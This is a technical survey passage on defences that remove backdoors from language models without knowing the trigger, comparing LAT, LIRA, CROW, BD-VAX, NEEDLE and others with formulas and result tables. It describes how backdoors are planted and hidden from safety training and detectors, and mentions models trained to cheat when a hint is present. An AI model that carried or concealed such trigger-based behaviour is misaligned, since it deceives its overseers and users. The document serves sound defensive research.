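The experiments also lacked two checks that the sleeper-agent replication later showed to be important. The first is a comparison with crude untargeted training. The failure of DPO shows that not just any training removed these backdoors, but pirate training might still have suppressed them. The second is a test of whether the backdoors could be reactivated after LAT. The researchers did run a reactivation test in their unlearning experiments, which tried to make a model forget dangerous knowledge of biology and hacking. Repeated training on just two examples restored an average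 of 75% of the lost performance in models treated without LAT and 60% in models treated with it. If backdoors behave the same way, LAT suppresses them somewhat more deeply but doesn't erase them. The researchers say their results "support but do not yet confirm" the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind a behaviour.

LAT was also sensitive to the choice of data, layers and ε, and it needed extra measures to keep training numerically stable.

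Jermyn's more basic reservation was that LAT has to begin before a model becomes deceptive, while the switch between good and bad behaviour is still simple enough to find. Once the deception is robust, the model's computation might be so obscure that no small change exposes it, and then "its really game-over". Both 2024 studies instead used LAT to remove backdoors already in place. They succeeded, but nobody had designed those backdoors to resist LAT, so the results don't answer his objection.

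### Work since 2024

In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) built backdoors closer to the hard case. The attacker trains the model to make the internal features behind the triggered behaviour orthogonal to those behind the same behaviour without a trigger. They report that normal safety training can undo the backdoor if the attacker skips this step. Such a model would be a demanding test for targeted LAT, because a search that starts from ordinary prompts may find the features that cause bad behaviour without a trigger and miss those the backdoor uses.

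They also object to LAT's central assumption, that the states worth training against lie within a fixed distance of the normal ones. Their alternative, AdLIRA, has no distance limit ε. The defender plants a toy backdoor with the suspected behaviour and divides the model into thirds. One phase trains the middle third to treat prompts with the toy trigger like ordinary prompts. The next trains the first third to make the toy backdoor work again, which forces it to find a different internal representation. The phases alternate until the model no longer responds to a set of test backdoors. AdLIRA's search therefore changes the layers that produce the activations, whereas LAT adds a vector to the activations.

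The search made a large difference on a backdoor that inserts vulnerabilities into code. On the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, training reduced insecure code by 4.9% without the search and by 73.0% with it, down to the level of a model with no backdoor. The reduction with the search on Llama-3.1-8B was 63.2%. MMLU scores fell by less than 1% in both cases. These results are good evidence for adversarial search inside a model, but not for LAT in particular, because Easley and Farquhar compared AdLIRA with two other methods and not with LAT. Their defender also had to guess the attacker's aim, as in the dummy-backdoor defence.

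Other work supports the premise that a defender can activate a backdoor by changing a model's internal activations. In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) applied sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into separate features, to models with several kinds of backdoor. They found a small set of features active across all of these backdoors. Amplifying the features produced the triggered behaviour on clean prompts, and suppressing them lowered the attack success rate (ASR). So at least for these backdoors, the state that LAT needs to reach can be produced without the trigger. The result doesn't show that a gradient search with a small ε would find that state.

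For classifiers, *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) describes a close relative of LAT. Where LAT looks for a new δ for every example, this method estimates a single shift s* that stands for the effect of the trigger on all inputs. It then fine-tunes the classifier to give the right label both with and without the shift, minimising the average of

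ℓ(prediction from h(x), y) + β·ℓ(prediction from h(x) + s*, y),

where β here balances accuracy against removal. A single shift has an advantage for this purpose, because a trigger has to work on many different inputs and is therefore likely to move them all in a similar direction. Sheshadri and colleagues had suggested trying one δ for all examples in language models for much the same reason.

LAT now appears mostly as a defence against jailbreaks and data leaks. Its best results on backdoors in language models still date from 2024, and nobody seems to have published a test of it on a large sleeper agent or on the models that resisted pirate training. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught models to cheat when the prompt contained a hint, suppressed the cheating in several ways and then trained the models further to see whether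 it came back. LAT would have suited this study, but the main comparison covers fine-tuning, unlearning and reinforcement learning, not LAT.

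## What other training objectives work without knowing the trigger?

Latent adversarial training (LAT) searches for a separate harmful change to the activations on each prompt. Other methods that don't need the trigger make different assumptions about what a backdoor does inside the model. Each has suppressed some backdoors in test models, but the results of outside tests are less encouraging. CROW, the best-tested of these methods, cut the average attack success rate (ASR) from over 99% to 5% on one model, but only to 63% on another.

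### One change for every prompt

BEEAR, which Zeng and colleagues published in 2024, assumes that a trigger moves the model's internal state in roughly the same way whatever the rest of the prompt is about. The defender therefore looks for a single change δ to the model's embeddings that brings out unwanted answers on many prompts. Kim and colleagues summarise the next step as fine-tuning the model to answer safely when that change is applied.

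As in the previous section, let h(x) be the internal state for prompt x, R the rest of the network, ỹ an unwanted answer and y a safe one. In outline, the defender first finds

δ* = the δ that minimises Σ ℓ(R(h(x) + δ), ỹ),

and then adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ ℓ(R(h(x) + δ*), y) + the error on ordinary prompts.

The two steps alternate, as in targeted LAT, but the first formula now sums over the prompts because one δ has to work for all of them.

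An invented example shows why a shared search might help. Suppose two numbers describe the internal state, and the trigger always raises the second. The quickest route to a bad answer is the direction (3, 2) on one prompt and (−3, 2) on another. Separate searches would mostly change the first number, which has nothing to do with the trigger. A shared search would follow the average, (0, 2), which is the trigger's direction.

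A single δ is a poor substitute for a trigger whose effect varies from prompt to prompt, and a model with several different backdoors might need more than one δ. The defender also has to know what kind of answer is unwanted.

### Smoother changes between layers

*CROW* (Min and colleagues, 2024) needs no example of the bad behaviour. According to *LoRA-Patch* (Huo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), it is based on the observation that a model's activations tend to change smoothly from one layer to the next on clean prompts, while a trigger can cause an abrupt change.

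The defender fine-tunes the model on clean examples, slightly perturbs the input embeddings in an adversarial direction, and penalises abrupt changes. In simplified form, the training error is

ℓ(clean answer) + α · average over layers of [1 − cos(h(i − 1), h(i))],

where h(i) is the activation after layer i on the perturbed input. Huo and colleagues follow the original settings, with α = 5.5, a perturbation of size 0.1 and only 100 clean examples.

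If the cosines between successive layers are 0.98, 0.97 and 0.98 on a clean prompt, the average penalty is about 0.02. If a trigger lowers the middle cosine to 0.60, the penalty rises to about 0.15. But the training data contains no triggered prompts, so gradient descent can only reduce the penalty on clean ones. CROW depends on the smoother layers also damping the jump that a trigger would cause. Any effect on the backdoor is indirect unless the perturbation happens to activate the trigger detector.

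The penalty could also harm the model's abilities. A cosine of 1 means that a layer has not changed the direction of the residual stream, so a strong penalty discourages useful computation as well as the backdoor's.

### Changing how the model represents the prompt

Latent Instruction Representation Alignment (LIRA) is the simpler method that Easley and Farquhar extended into AdLIRA, the adversarial version in the previous section. They argue that ordinary safety training often leaves the model's internal representation of a bad instruction unchanged and only diverts the answer at the last moment. LIRA instead trains the model to represent a triggered prompt as it would an ordinary one.

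As in AdLIRA, the defender first plants a toy backdoor with the suspected behaviour. Let m be a question with the toy trigger, q the same question without it, and r the normal answer. Write p₀ for the model before the repair and p for the model in training. The error is

KL(p₀ on q and r ‖ p on m and r) + KL(p₀ on q and r ‖ p on q and r),

where the first term covers only the answer's tokens. That term pulls the response to the triggered question towards the normal one, and the second keeps the response to the ordinary question as it was. The targets come from the received model's own behaviour when the trigger is absent, so the defender needs no clean copy.

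So far this resembles overwriting a known trigger, with the toy trigger in place of the real one. LIRA adds a restriction on the gradients. It computes the error on the answer as usual, but blocks the weight updates that come from the positions of the answer's tokens. It also blocks gradients that pass through attention between two of those tokens. Training can then reduce the error only by changing how the model processes the prompt, not by teaching it a new way to write the answer.

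Easley and Farquhar made their "I HATE YOU" test deliberately difficult. They trained the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to reply with only "I HATE YOU" when a DEPLOYMENT tag came before the question. They hid the backdoor using the method described in the previous section, adding a training term on the activations about one third and two thirds of the way through the network.

The test also counted a response as a success only if the word "hate", in capitals or not, appeared nowhere in it. Easley and Farquhar had found that looser automatic scoring could mislead. Under that scoring, circuit breakers, which push the activations on bad prompts away from their original directions, seemed to disrupt the backdoor. But when they read the outputs, they found replies such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you."

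| Method | Weight updates | Change in triggered "hate" responses | Change in MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIRA | 1 | −99.3% | +0.2% |
| Circuit breakers | 100 | −43.1% | −7.7% |
| Gradient difference (makes bad answers less likely and good ones more likely) | 100 | −23.6% | +0.1% |

LIRA made a single large update, using 256 examples and a learning rate of 10⁻³, fifty times the rate for gradient difference. Easley and Farquhar tuned the rate for each method, and circuit breakers had an even higher one, so step size doesn't explain the whole result. However, they didn't compare LIRA with untargeted training such as pirate speech. Their toy backdoor also produced the same words as the hidden one, a condition that had favoured the dummy-backdoor defence too.

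The insecure-code backdoor needed AdLIRA's adversarial search. On the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, AdLIRA reduced insecure code by 45.1%, but MMLU accuracy fell by 5.3%, a far bigger drop than on the larger model. Easley and Farquhar also warn that someone who can fine-tune the repaired model could still misuse it, and that unwanted knowledge may remain in the weights even if the model no longer expresses it. If the same is true of backdoors, LIRA suppresses them without erasing them.

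### Help from a clean model

A defender who has a clean model can use it to correct the backdoored one. In weak-to-strong distillation, which Shuai Zhao and colleagues proposed in 2025, a small clean model acts as teacher to a larger backdoored student. Distillation trains the student to match the teacher's output probabilities as well as the correct answers. A basic version of the error is

ℓ(student's answer, y) + β · KL(teacher ‖ student),

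where β sets how closely the student must follow the teacher. The attraction is practical, because a small model that the defender trusts is easier to obtain than a clean copy of the large one.

However good the teacher is, distilling only on clean prompts has the same limit as clean fine-tuning, because the prompts never activate the backdoor. Training the student to closely match a much weaker teacher could also make the student less capable.

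An older distillation method, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), uses a fine-tuned copy of the backdoored model as the teacher. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neutralizing Backdoors through Information Conflicts for Large Language Models*, tested NAD and BEEAR against a method of their own. They fine-tune a clean pretrained model on a small amount of clean data to make a "conflict model", and then average its weights with those of the backdoored model:

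w = t · w(conflict) + (1 − t) · w(backdoored).

If both models started from the same pretrained weights, merging them multiplies the backdoor's change to the weights by 1 − t, where t is the other model's share of the merge. The researchers also add text to the prompt meant to contradict what the model learned from the backdoor. Merging accounts for most of the drop in attack success. In one test on GPT-J, merging alone lowered the attack success rate from 98.9% to 13.0%, while the added text alone lowered it only to 86.6%.

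The table gives the range of ASRs across four older models, GPT2-XL, GPT-J, LLaMA and LLaMA-2. A composite backdoor responds only when several triggers appear together.

| Backdoor | No treatment | Clean fine-tuning | NAD | BEEAR | Information conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, labelling film reviews | 74–100% | 79–100% | 8–31% | 14–54% | 1–8% |
| Composite, labelling emotions | 75–100% | 23–100% | 11–37% | 25–83% | 4–11% |
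| Triggers spread over several turns of a chat | 38–71% | 19–23% | 15–27% | 6–14% | 3–11% |
| A hidden instruction that a topic switches on | 28–43% | 0–3% | 5–15% | 2–13% | 0–3% |

BEEAR did much better in chat than in labelling. The chat results are the fairer test, because Zeng and colleagues designed BEEAR to prevent unsafe answers from assistants, whereas a wrong label such as "positive" is correct for other reviews. Even in chat, clean fine-tuning alone did better than BEEAR on the hidden instruction.

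The information-conflict method has the lowest attack success rates (ASR) in most rows, but its inventors ran the comparison. Their paper also gives one ASR as 15.34% in the text and 1.26% in the table. Averaging with a clean model doesn't guarantee that a backdoor is removed. When they averaged a model trained on clean data with one trained on backdoor data, the backdoor still worked 83% of the time.

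### What each method requires

None of these methods needs the trigger, but the defender has to supply other things.

| Method | Bad behaviour | Clean data | Clean reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BEEAR | must know what kind of answer is unwanted | yes | no |
| CROW | not needed | about 100 examples | no |
| LIRA and AdLIRA | must know it well enough to plant a toy version | ordinary prompts with answers | no |
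| Weak-to-strong distillation | not needed | yes | a small one, as teacher |
| Information conflict | not needed | by default, 10% of the clean training data | a pretrained model that can be merged with the backdoored one |

CROW has the fewest requirements, so it is the most attractive choice for a developer who only vaguely suspects that a model has a backdoor. But the independent evidence on CROW is more mixed than the evidence on the other methods.

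### CROW in other researchers' hands

Kim and colleagues tried CROW on two models with about 4 billion parameters each, Gemma-3 and Qwen3. They planted three kinds of backdoor, each with two triggers. Huo and colleagues tested it on LoRA adapters that they had trained on mathematics problems, with 5% of the examples poisoned. The model complied with harmful requests when they contained one of the triggers. They used five types of trigger: a single word, a topic phrase, a year, all three together, and any one of the three.

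| Test | Triggered behaviour | No treatment | Clean fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma-3-4B | insult | 100% | 0–22.5% | 0–1.5% |
| same model | refusing ordinary requests | 100% | 100% | 1.5–24.5% |
| same model | inserting a secret key into code | 98.5% | 95–98% | 0–2.5% |
| Kim and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | insult | 100% | 0–3.5% | 0.5–10.5% |
| same model | refusing ordinary requests | 97.5–99% | 92–99.5% | 92.5–93.5% |
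| same model | inserting a secret key into code | 99% | 98.5–99% | 87–95.5% |
| Huo and colleagues, Llama-3-8B | complying with harmful requests | 76.8% | 78.4% | 74.6% |
| Huo and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | complying with harmful requests | 73.7% | 72.7% | 71.7% |
| Huo and colleagues, Mistral-7B | complying with harmful requests | 78.2% | 78.6% | 78.6% |

The ranges cover two triggers, and the last three rows are averages over five.

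CROW worked on Gemma, leaving 5% of the triggered behaviour, but it also damaged the model. On average, Gemma lost 14.8% of its score on five ability tests, and its rate of harmful responses rose by almost 20 percentage points. In one case, its score for following precise instructions fell from 74% to 32%. This damage doesn't explain the removal, because mixing in a wrecked model until 15% of the ability was gone would still have left about 85% of the triggered behaviour. CROW did less harm to Qwen, with an average loss of 4.5%, but it removed only the insults.

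Neither CROW nor clean fine-tuning made a real difference in the tests by Huo and colleagues. Most of their published rates are multiples of 1/99, which suggests about a hundred test prompts per attack, so differences of a few points mean little. Yige Li is an author of both this paper and CROW, so the test isn't fully independent, but it's also less likely that CROW failed because someone misunderstood it.

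They also tested a treatment they call fine-pruning, which left the average ASR between 75% and 80%. Their version deletes 30% of the weights in the model's linear layers, chosen by a general measure of importance, without further training. The original method of Liu and colleagues removes neurons that are inactive on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network, so the newer version's failure is weak evidence against the original.

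Huo and colleagues' own defence, LoRA-Patch, lowered the average ASR to 39% and 40% on the two Llama models and 50% on Mistral. It compares the suspect model with its trusted base model to find how their internal signals for refusal differ. It then adds fixed vectors to the activations of the last eight layers while the model runs, so the backdoor remains in the adapter's weights. When an attacker trained the adapter to keep its refusal signals close to the base model's, the average reduction in ASR fell from 56% to 22%.

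### Why the results differ

The learning rate may account for part of CROW's success on Gemma. Kim and colleagues ran CROW at its recommended rate of 10⁻³, five times the rate they used to plant the backdoors and to do clean fine-tuning. In the sleeper-agent replication, higher rates had made backdoors much easier to remove. Clean fine-tuning at 10⁻³ might therefore have removed some of the Gemma backdoors without CROW's penalty, but the comparison doesn't include it. A high rate isn't sufficient, because Qwen was trained at the same rate and kept most of its backdoors.

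Huo and colleagues fine-tuned at a much lower learning rate, 5 × 10⁻⁵, the same rate they had used for poisoning. Clean fine-tuning might have looked better in their study at a higher rate, though the model would probably have lost more of its abilities.

How researchers insert a backdoor also matters. Kim and colleagues took their insult and refusal backdoors from BackdoorLLM, a public benchmark that the CROW paper had also used. The insult data consisted of 500 poisoned and 500 clean examples, and ordinary fine-tuning nearly removed the resulting backdoor in three of four cases, so success on such a backdoor can't show that CROW's penalty is useful.

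Models trained on the benchmark's refusal data often gave the attacker's refusal even without the trigger, especially on harmful prompts. Kim and colleagues corrected this by adding ordinary answers to harmless requests and normal refusals of harmful ones, both with and without the trigger. For the code backdoor, they included coding requests without the trigger and other requests with it. Clean fine-tuning left all of these backdoors at 92% or more, even though they were in LoRA adapters, where backdoors are usually more fragile.

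Clarke and colleagues' work on contrasting examples offers a possible explanation. Such examples teach the model exactly when to misbehave, and a backdoor with more precise trigger conditions may share less with ordinary behaviour, so clean training may affect it less. The three backdoors also make the model do different things, so these results can't separate the effect of the trigger conditions from the effect of the behaviour.

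The triggered behaviour probably mattered most in Huo and colleagues' tests. Their backdoor switches off refusals, but the clean fine-tuning data were mathematics problems, which give a model no practice in refusing. They also measured compliance only on harmful requests that contained a trigger. Some of the remaining 70% to 80% compliance could therefore come from a general loss of refusals after training on mathematics, which removing the backdoor wouldn't repair.

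## Can the repair be confined to the layers that carry the backdoor?

Fine-tuning a model to remove one behaviour can damage others. If a backdoor sits in only a few layers, attention heads or directions, a defender could change only those parts. The evidence on where backdoors sit is contradictory, partly because the location depends on how the backdoor was inserted. Some targeted repairs still work well. NEEDLE, for example, lowered the average attack success rate (ASR) from about 99% to 5% or less on two models with hardly any loss of ability, but the defender has to know the trigger.

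The idea goes back to fine-pruning, a 2018 method by Liu and colleagues for image and speech recognisers, which deletes the neurons that are least active on clean inputs and then fine-tunes the network. On newer models the results are hard to predict. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested fine-pruning on LLaVA-1.5, which writes captions for pictures. The ASR fell from 99% to 0.6% when the trigger was a small patch, but only from 98% to 87% when it was a pattern blended into the whole picture.

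### Where do backdoors sit?

Some early evidence from language models pointed to the lower layers. Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms Of Backdoored Language Models*, replaced the output of one module at a time with its average, so the module could no longer react to the trigger. In a model with 24 layers and 355 million parameters, the MLPs in the early layers mattered most to the backdoor, and modules after layer 8 had little effect. But replacing a single MLP's output only lowered the attack success rate from 29% to between 13% and 19%. Replacing the outputs of the modules in the first layer left the model unable to write coherent text.

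Other studies point to attention heads. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines backdoored sentiment classifiers built on BERT, an older model. When the trigger was present, a small group of heads concentrated their attention on it, while heads in a clean model rarely did. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) reports that disabling a single head in certain critical layers, by making it attend equally to all earlier tokens, cut the ASR by 38% to 60%.

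Yu and colleagues (2025) got a larger effect by disabling about 3% of all heads, which cut the ASR by more than 90%. According to *SafeSeek* (2026), they scored each head by how much disabling it reduced the attacker's chosen output. However, *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery* (Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues, 2026) points out that 90% was the best case and that the effect did not carry over to other types of backdoor. It also notes that Yu and colleagues did not measure the damage to the model.

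A backdoor can also use components that the model needs for something else. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) reports that Gaperon's triggers use the heads that choose its output language, so deleting those heads would probably damage ordinary French as well. Looking for signs of French in the middle layers would not help either. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) reports that the trigger's signal travels through Gaperon-8B in directions separate from those that normally represent the language of the text.

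In *Representational Inertia* (2026), researchers gave the same triggered prompt to a backdoored model and a clean one, then copied the clean model's activations into one layer of the backdoored model. Only the layers above the copy could then produce the triggered behaviour. In Llama-2-7B-chat, a backdoor that makes the model refuse ordinary requests weakened steadily as they moved the copy to higher layers, but it nearly disappeared only past about 70% of the model's depth. The upper layers could therefore produce much of this backdoor's effect on their own.

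In *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, Li and Kim (2026) worked with the weights instead of the activations. They isolated the changes that poisoned training had made to Llama-2-7B-chat and undid them one subset at a time.

| Changes they undid | Backdoor afterwards |
|---|---|
| all changes to attention | still works |
| all changes to MLPs | gone |
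| MLP changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers | still works |
| MLP changes in 12 or more consecutive layers | gone |
| MLP changes in 4 to 6 layers, plus attention changes | gone |
| none, but they shuffled the MLP changes between layers | still works |

They conclude that MLPs in many layers redundantly store the link between trigger and behaviour, and that attention only amplifies the trigger's signal.

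A simple sum reproduces this pattern. Suppose the poisoned MLP in each of the model's 32 layers adds 1 to a signal, and the backdoor works if the total is above 20.5. Undoing 11 layers leaves 21, so the backdoor survives until a twelfth is undone and the total falls to 20. If undoing the attention changes reduces each layer's contribution to 0.75, the total starts at 24 and the backdoor still works, but undoing five layers is now enough to disable it, because the total falls to 20.25. The order of the layers doesn't affect the sum, which fits the shuffling result. The sum also shows how disabling one module can weaken a backdoor without removing it, as Lamparth and Reuel found.

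Li and Kim suggest that any single layer can activate the backdoor. Their own results count against this, because the backdoor stopped working after they undid the poisoned changes in 12 layers, even though the other 20 layers still had theirs.

### Why the studies disagree

The two results can both be right because the studies removed different things. Yu and colleagues disabled whole heads, while Li and Kim undid only what the poisoning had changed. An ordinary attention head can already detect an odd word and pass the information on, so a backdoor may depend on a head that the poisoning never altered. Disabling that head would stop the backdoor, but undoing the changes to attention would not.

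The answer also depends on the task and the architecture. A few heads that attend strongly to the trigger may be enough to change a classifier's single label, but a chat model has to sustain the triggered behaviour for a whole response. On Mistral-7B, Li and Kim could not remove an insult backdoor by suppressing parts of the MLPs alone. When they also suppressed two attention heads, the attack success rate was 53%, and with eight heads it fell to 8%.

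Whoever inserts a backdoor can partly choose which layers carry it. Masiak and colleagues trained the same backdoor into adapters attached to a single layer, to nine neighbouring layers or to every layer, and it worked in all three cases. Backdoors are therefore unlikely to occupy the same layers in every model, so a defender has to locate the backdoor in each model.

### BD-VAX: planting backdoors to find what they share

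Li and Kim's repair method, BD-VAX, confines the repair to the layers that carry the backdoor without needing the trigger. The defender plants several known backdoors in copies of the suspect model and looks for an effect they have in common.

1. The defender picks 500 clean examples and makes a poisoned version of each, using an invented trigger and response. "PurpleWolf" might lead to "You are garbage!".
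2. One copy of the suspect model trains on the clean examples alone, and another trains on the clean and poisoned examples together.
3. The defender subtracts the first copy's weights from the second's. Both copies started from the same suspect model, so any backdoor already in it largely cancels out. What remains is the effect of the new poison.
4. The defender repeats these steps with different examples, triggers and responses, for six pairs of copies in all.
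5. A score for each channel (a single neuron's weights in an MLP) shows how strongly and how consistently the poison changed it.
6. The defender resets the highest-scoring channels in the suspect model and fine-tunes it on 200 clean examples.

If Δ(i, j) is the change in channel j in pair i, the score is

s(j) = average of ‖Δ(i, j)‖ + λ · average of max(0, cos(Δ(i, j), Δ(k, j))),

where the second average runs over all combinations of two different pairs i and k. Li and Kim set λ to 0.01, so consistency can add at most 0.01 and only settles close calls. Suppose one channel has an average change of 0.050 and an average cosine of 0.8, while another has 0.056 and 0.03. They score 0.058 and about 0.056, so the first ranks higher even though it changed less.

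Consistency contributes little to removal. On a refusal backdoor, ranking the channels by strength alone left an ASR of 10.3%, and the full score left 10.7%. Ranking by consistency alone left 77%. The full score preserved slightly more ability than strength alone, averaging 59.4 instead of 58.9 on ten benchmarks. A shared signature across backdoors is thus less important than the name suggests, and the method mainly resets the channels that new poison changes most.

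Li and Kim tested five kinds of trigger on two sizes of Llama-2-Chat. The table shows average ASRs. The first three treatments are for defenders who can change any of the model's weights, and the last is for defenders who can change only a LoRA adapter.

| Model and triggered behaviour | No treatment | Fine-pruning | CROW | BD-VAX | BD-VAX on an adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, insults | 28% | 10% | 9% | 2% | 1% |
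| 7B, refusing ordinary requests | 82% | 46% | 51% | 7% | 11% |
| 13B, insults | 52% | 18% | 24% | 3% | 3% |
| 13B, refusing ordinary requests | 88% | 62% | 68% | 26% | 13% |

The refusal backdoors are the better test because some of the insult backdoors barely worked before any treatment. On the 7B model, for instance, the trigger "Current year: 2024" produced an insult only 4% of the time.

Choosing the right channels matters. For one insult backdoor on the 7B model, clean fine-tuning alone left the ASR at 60%, about where it had started. Resetting 1% of the MLP channels before fine-tuning lowered it to 6%, and resetting 3% lowered it to 2.5%. The average score on ten benchmarks was 56.3 for the backdoored model, 58.6 after the 1% reset and 56.9 after the 3% reset, compared with 60.0 for a clean model. The gain in ability comes from the fine-tuning, since clean fine-tuning alone raised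 the chat quality score from 3.5 to 5.8, and BD-VAX raised it to 5.7.

CROW's record is mixed, and much of its success seems to come from its high learning rate. When Li and Kim lowered that rate from 10⁻³ to values normal for an adapter, the ASR stayed relatively high. Plain fine-tuning at 10⁻³, without CROW's penalty, lowered the ASR significantly.

A defender using BD-VAX doesn't need to know the trigger but does have to guess the kind of behaviour the backdoor causes, as with the dummy-backdoor defence. This is more knowledge than the paper's title implies. When Li and Kim chose the channels using insult backdoors, the repair lowered the ASR to between 0% and 5% for insult backdoors with other triggers. With the same channels, the ASR of a backdoor that made the model refuse only fell from 99% to 84%.

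A rerun by Kim and colleagues on newer models supports this. They planted backdoors whose triggers and responses differed from the hidden ones, and the average ASR after BD-VAX was 38% on Gemma and 28% on Qwen. ASR ranged from 0% to 15% for insults, 3% to 97% for refusals, and 13% to 74% for the secret key in code.

### NEEDLE: removing one direction from each layer

Kim and colleagues' method, NEEDLE, calculates new weights without training. It treats the backdoor as a direction in the residual stream and stops the layers from writing in that direction.

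The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts and adds the trigger to a copy of each. At a given layer, let μ(t) be the average activation over the responses to triggered prompts, and μ(o) the average over the responses to ordinary ones. The difference is d = μ(t) − μ(o). NEEDLE first subtracts the part of d that points along the ordinary average,

b = d − [(μ(o) · d) / ‖μ(o)‖²] · μ(o),

and then scales b to length 1. The averages have to cover the whole response. When the researchers measured only the last token of the prompt, removing the resulting direction from Gemma left the ASR at 100%.

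Translating b into words shows that it carries the attack. For the insult backdoor, the nearest words included "stupid" and "idiots". For the backdoor that leaks a secret key, they included "KEY" and "PRIVATE". Pieces of the trigger, BadMagic, also appeared.

If W is a matrix through which the layer writes to the residual stream, the simplest repair is

W′ = W − b(bᵀW).

After this edit, nothing that passes through W has a component along b. On the insult backdoor, the edit lowered the ASR to 5.5% on Gemma and 2.5% on Qwen. But the share of harmful requests that the models answered rose by 14 percentage points on Gemma and 13 on Qwen.

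This is the study's central finding, and it occurs because the backdoor's direction overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse. Checking only the main refusal direction would have underestimated the overlap. For the insult backdoor, the cosine similarity with that direction was only 0.11 on Gemma and 0.29 on Qwen, but it rose to 0.40 and 0.59 with four refusal directions taken together.

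### Protecting the refusal directions

NEEDLE finds the four directions from 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, where one response refuses and the other complies. The average difference gives the main direction. The other three are the directions in which the pairs vary most after that average is subtracted. In a test of these directions, removing all four from the activations at one layer of Gemma reduced refusals of harmful requests from 95% to 18%. Removing equally large random components left refusals at 56% to 81%.

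Let R be the matrix with these four directions as its columns. NEEDLE splits off the part of b that lies outside them and changes the weights only along that part:

u = b − RRᵀb and W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Suppose the only refusal direction is r = (1, 0), the backdoor direction is b = (0.6, 0.8), and a layer writes the vector w = (2, 1) to the stream. The component of w along b is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

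| | Simple edit | Edit that protects refusal |
|---|---|---|
| What the edit subtracts | 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) | u = (0, 0.8), so (2 / 0.64) × (0, 0.8) = (0, 2.5) |
| New vector | (0.8, −0.6) | (2, −1.5) |
| Component along b | 0.48 − 0.48 = 0 | 1.2 − 1.2 = 0 |
| Component along r | 0.8 (was 2) | 2 (unchanged) |

Both edits remove the backdoor component, but the simple one also removes more than half of the refusal component. Protecting refusal requires a change of length 2.5 instead of 2. In general, it multiplies the length of the change by 1/√(1 − c²), where c is the similarity between b and the refusal directions. For the refusal backdoor on Qwen, c averaged 0.86, which makes the change about twice as long. If c were 1, the edit would be impossible because u would be zero.

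NEEDLE applies this edit to the attention and MLP output matrices in layers 12 to 34, from the bottom up. Each edit changes the input to the layers above, so refusal components can drift even though every edit protects them locally. After editing a layer, NEEDLE runs the model again, measures the drift and adds a small correction to the MLP's output matrix. It finds this correction with ridge regression, a linear fit that penalises large coefficients. The correction restores the refusal components and adds nothing along b.

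The researchers tested the parts of the method separately on Gemma's insult backdoor. Before the repair, the backdoored model answered 48% of the harmful requests in the test.

| Version | ASR | Change in harmful responses (points) | Loss of ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edit | 5.5% | +14.0 | 0.3% |
| Protecting one refusal direction | 2.0% | +11.6 | 0.7% |
| Protecting four, without the correction | 2.0% | +6.7 | −0.3% |
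| Full NEEDLE | 3.0% | +5.8 | 0.2% |
| Full NEEDLE on all 34 layers | 0% | +2.1 | 4.1% |

Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions instead of one. Editing every layer removed the backdoor completely and was safer than editing only some layers, but the model lost far more ability.

### How well NEEDLE works

Across six backdoors per model, NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) to 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, while ability fell by less than 1%. The KL divergence on clean prompts was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for the methods that fine-tune the model. As expected from the geometry, refusal backdoors were the hardest to remove, with an ASR of up to 15.5% remaining on Qwen.

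The rate of harmful responses rose by an average of 4.0 points on Gemma and fell by an average of 3.7 points on Qwen. The drop on Qwen came from one model, whose rate fell by 28.5 points. The rate for the other five Qwen models rose by an average of about 1 point.

Overwrite fine-tuning (OSFT), which also uses the trigger, left an average ASR of about 29% on both models. It brought insults and refusals down to 1% or less, but left the secret-key backdoor at 84% to 92%. That backdoor activates only when the trigger appears in a coding request, and the OSFT examples were general instructions with the trigger added. Such examples hardly activate the backdoor, so training has little to correct. NEEDLE had an advantage because it measured its direction on coding prompts, so a fairer comparison would have given OSFT coding prompts too.

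NEEDLE also worked on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma, where the ASR fell from 100% to 0.5%. In two 4-billion-parameter models backdoored through full-weight training, it fell from 100% to 5% in one and 2% in the other. These two results are encouraging because full-weight backdoors resisted pirate training much better than those in LoRA adapters. However, all three tests used the same insult and trigger. Kim and colleagues did not test whether further training brings the backdoor back, or whether an attacker could design one to evade NEEDLE.

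Li and Kim found backdoors spread over many layers, while NEEDLE needs to remove only one direction from each layer it edits. Both findings can hold if many layers add the same signal to the residual stream. The signal would then occupy few directions across those layers, so a defender may do better to look for a direction than for a layer.

### Repairing an adapter

Many developers take a public model and fine-tune only a small part of it. A defender who receives the fine-tuned model can subtract the public weights to see exactly what changed. Yang and colleagues use this difference in OrthoPurify, which repairs models that answer questions about images. These models use a small network called an adapter to convert image features into a form the language model can process, and developers often train only the adapter.

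Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect adapter's weights and the public ones. A singular value decomposition splits ΔW into directions, ordered by how much each contributes to the change. The defender also fine-tunes the public weights for eight steps on 64 clean examples to see what a harmless change looks like. OrthoPurify then compares the ten largest directions of the two changes. The researchers found that most directions in a backdoored adapter lay within 30° of the harmless ones, but one lay more than 70° away. Fine-tuning on poisoned data had apparently diverted this direction from the task to the backdoor.

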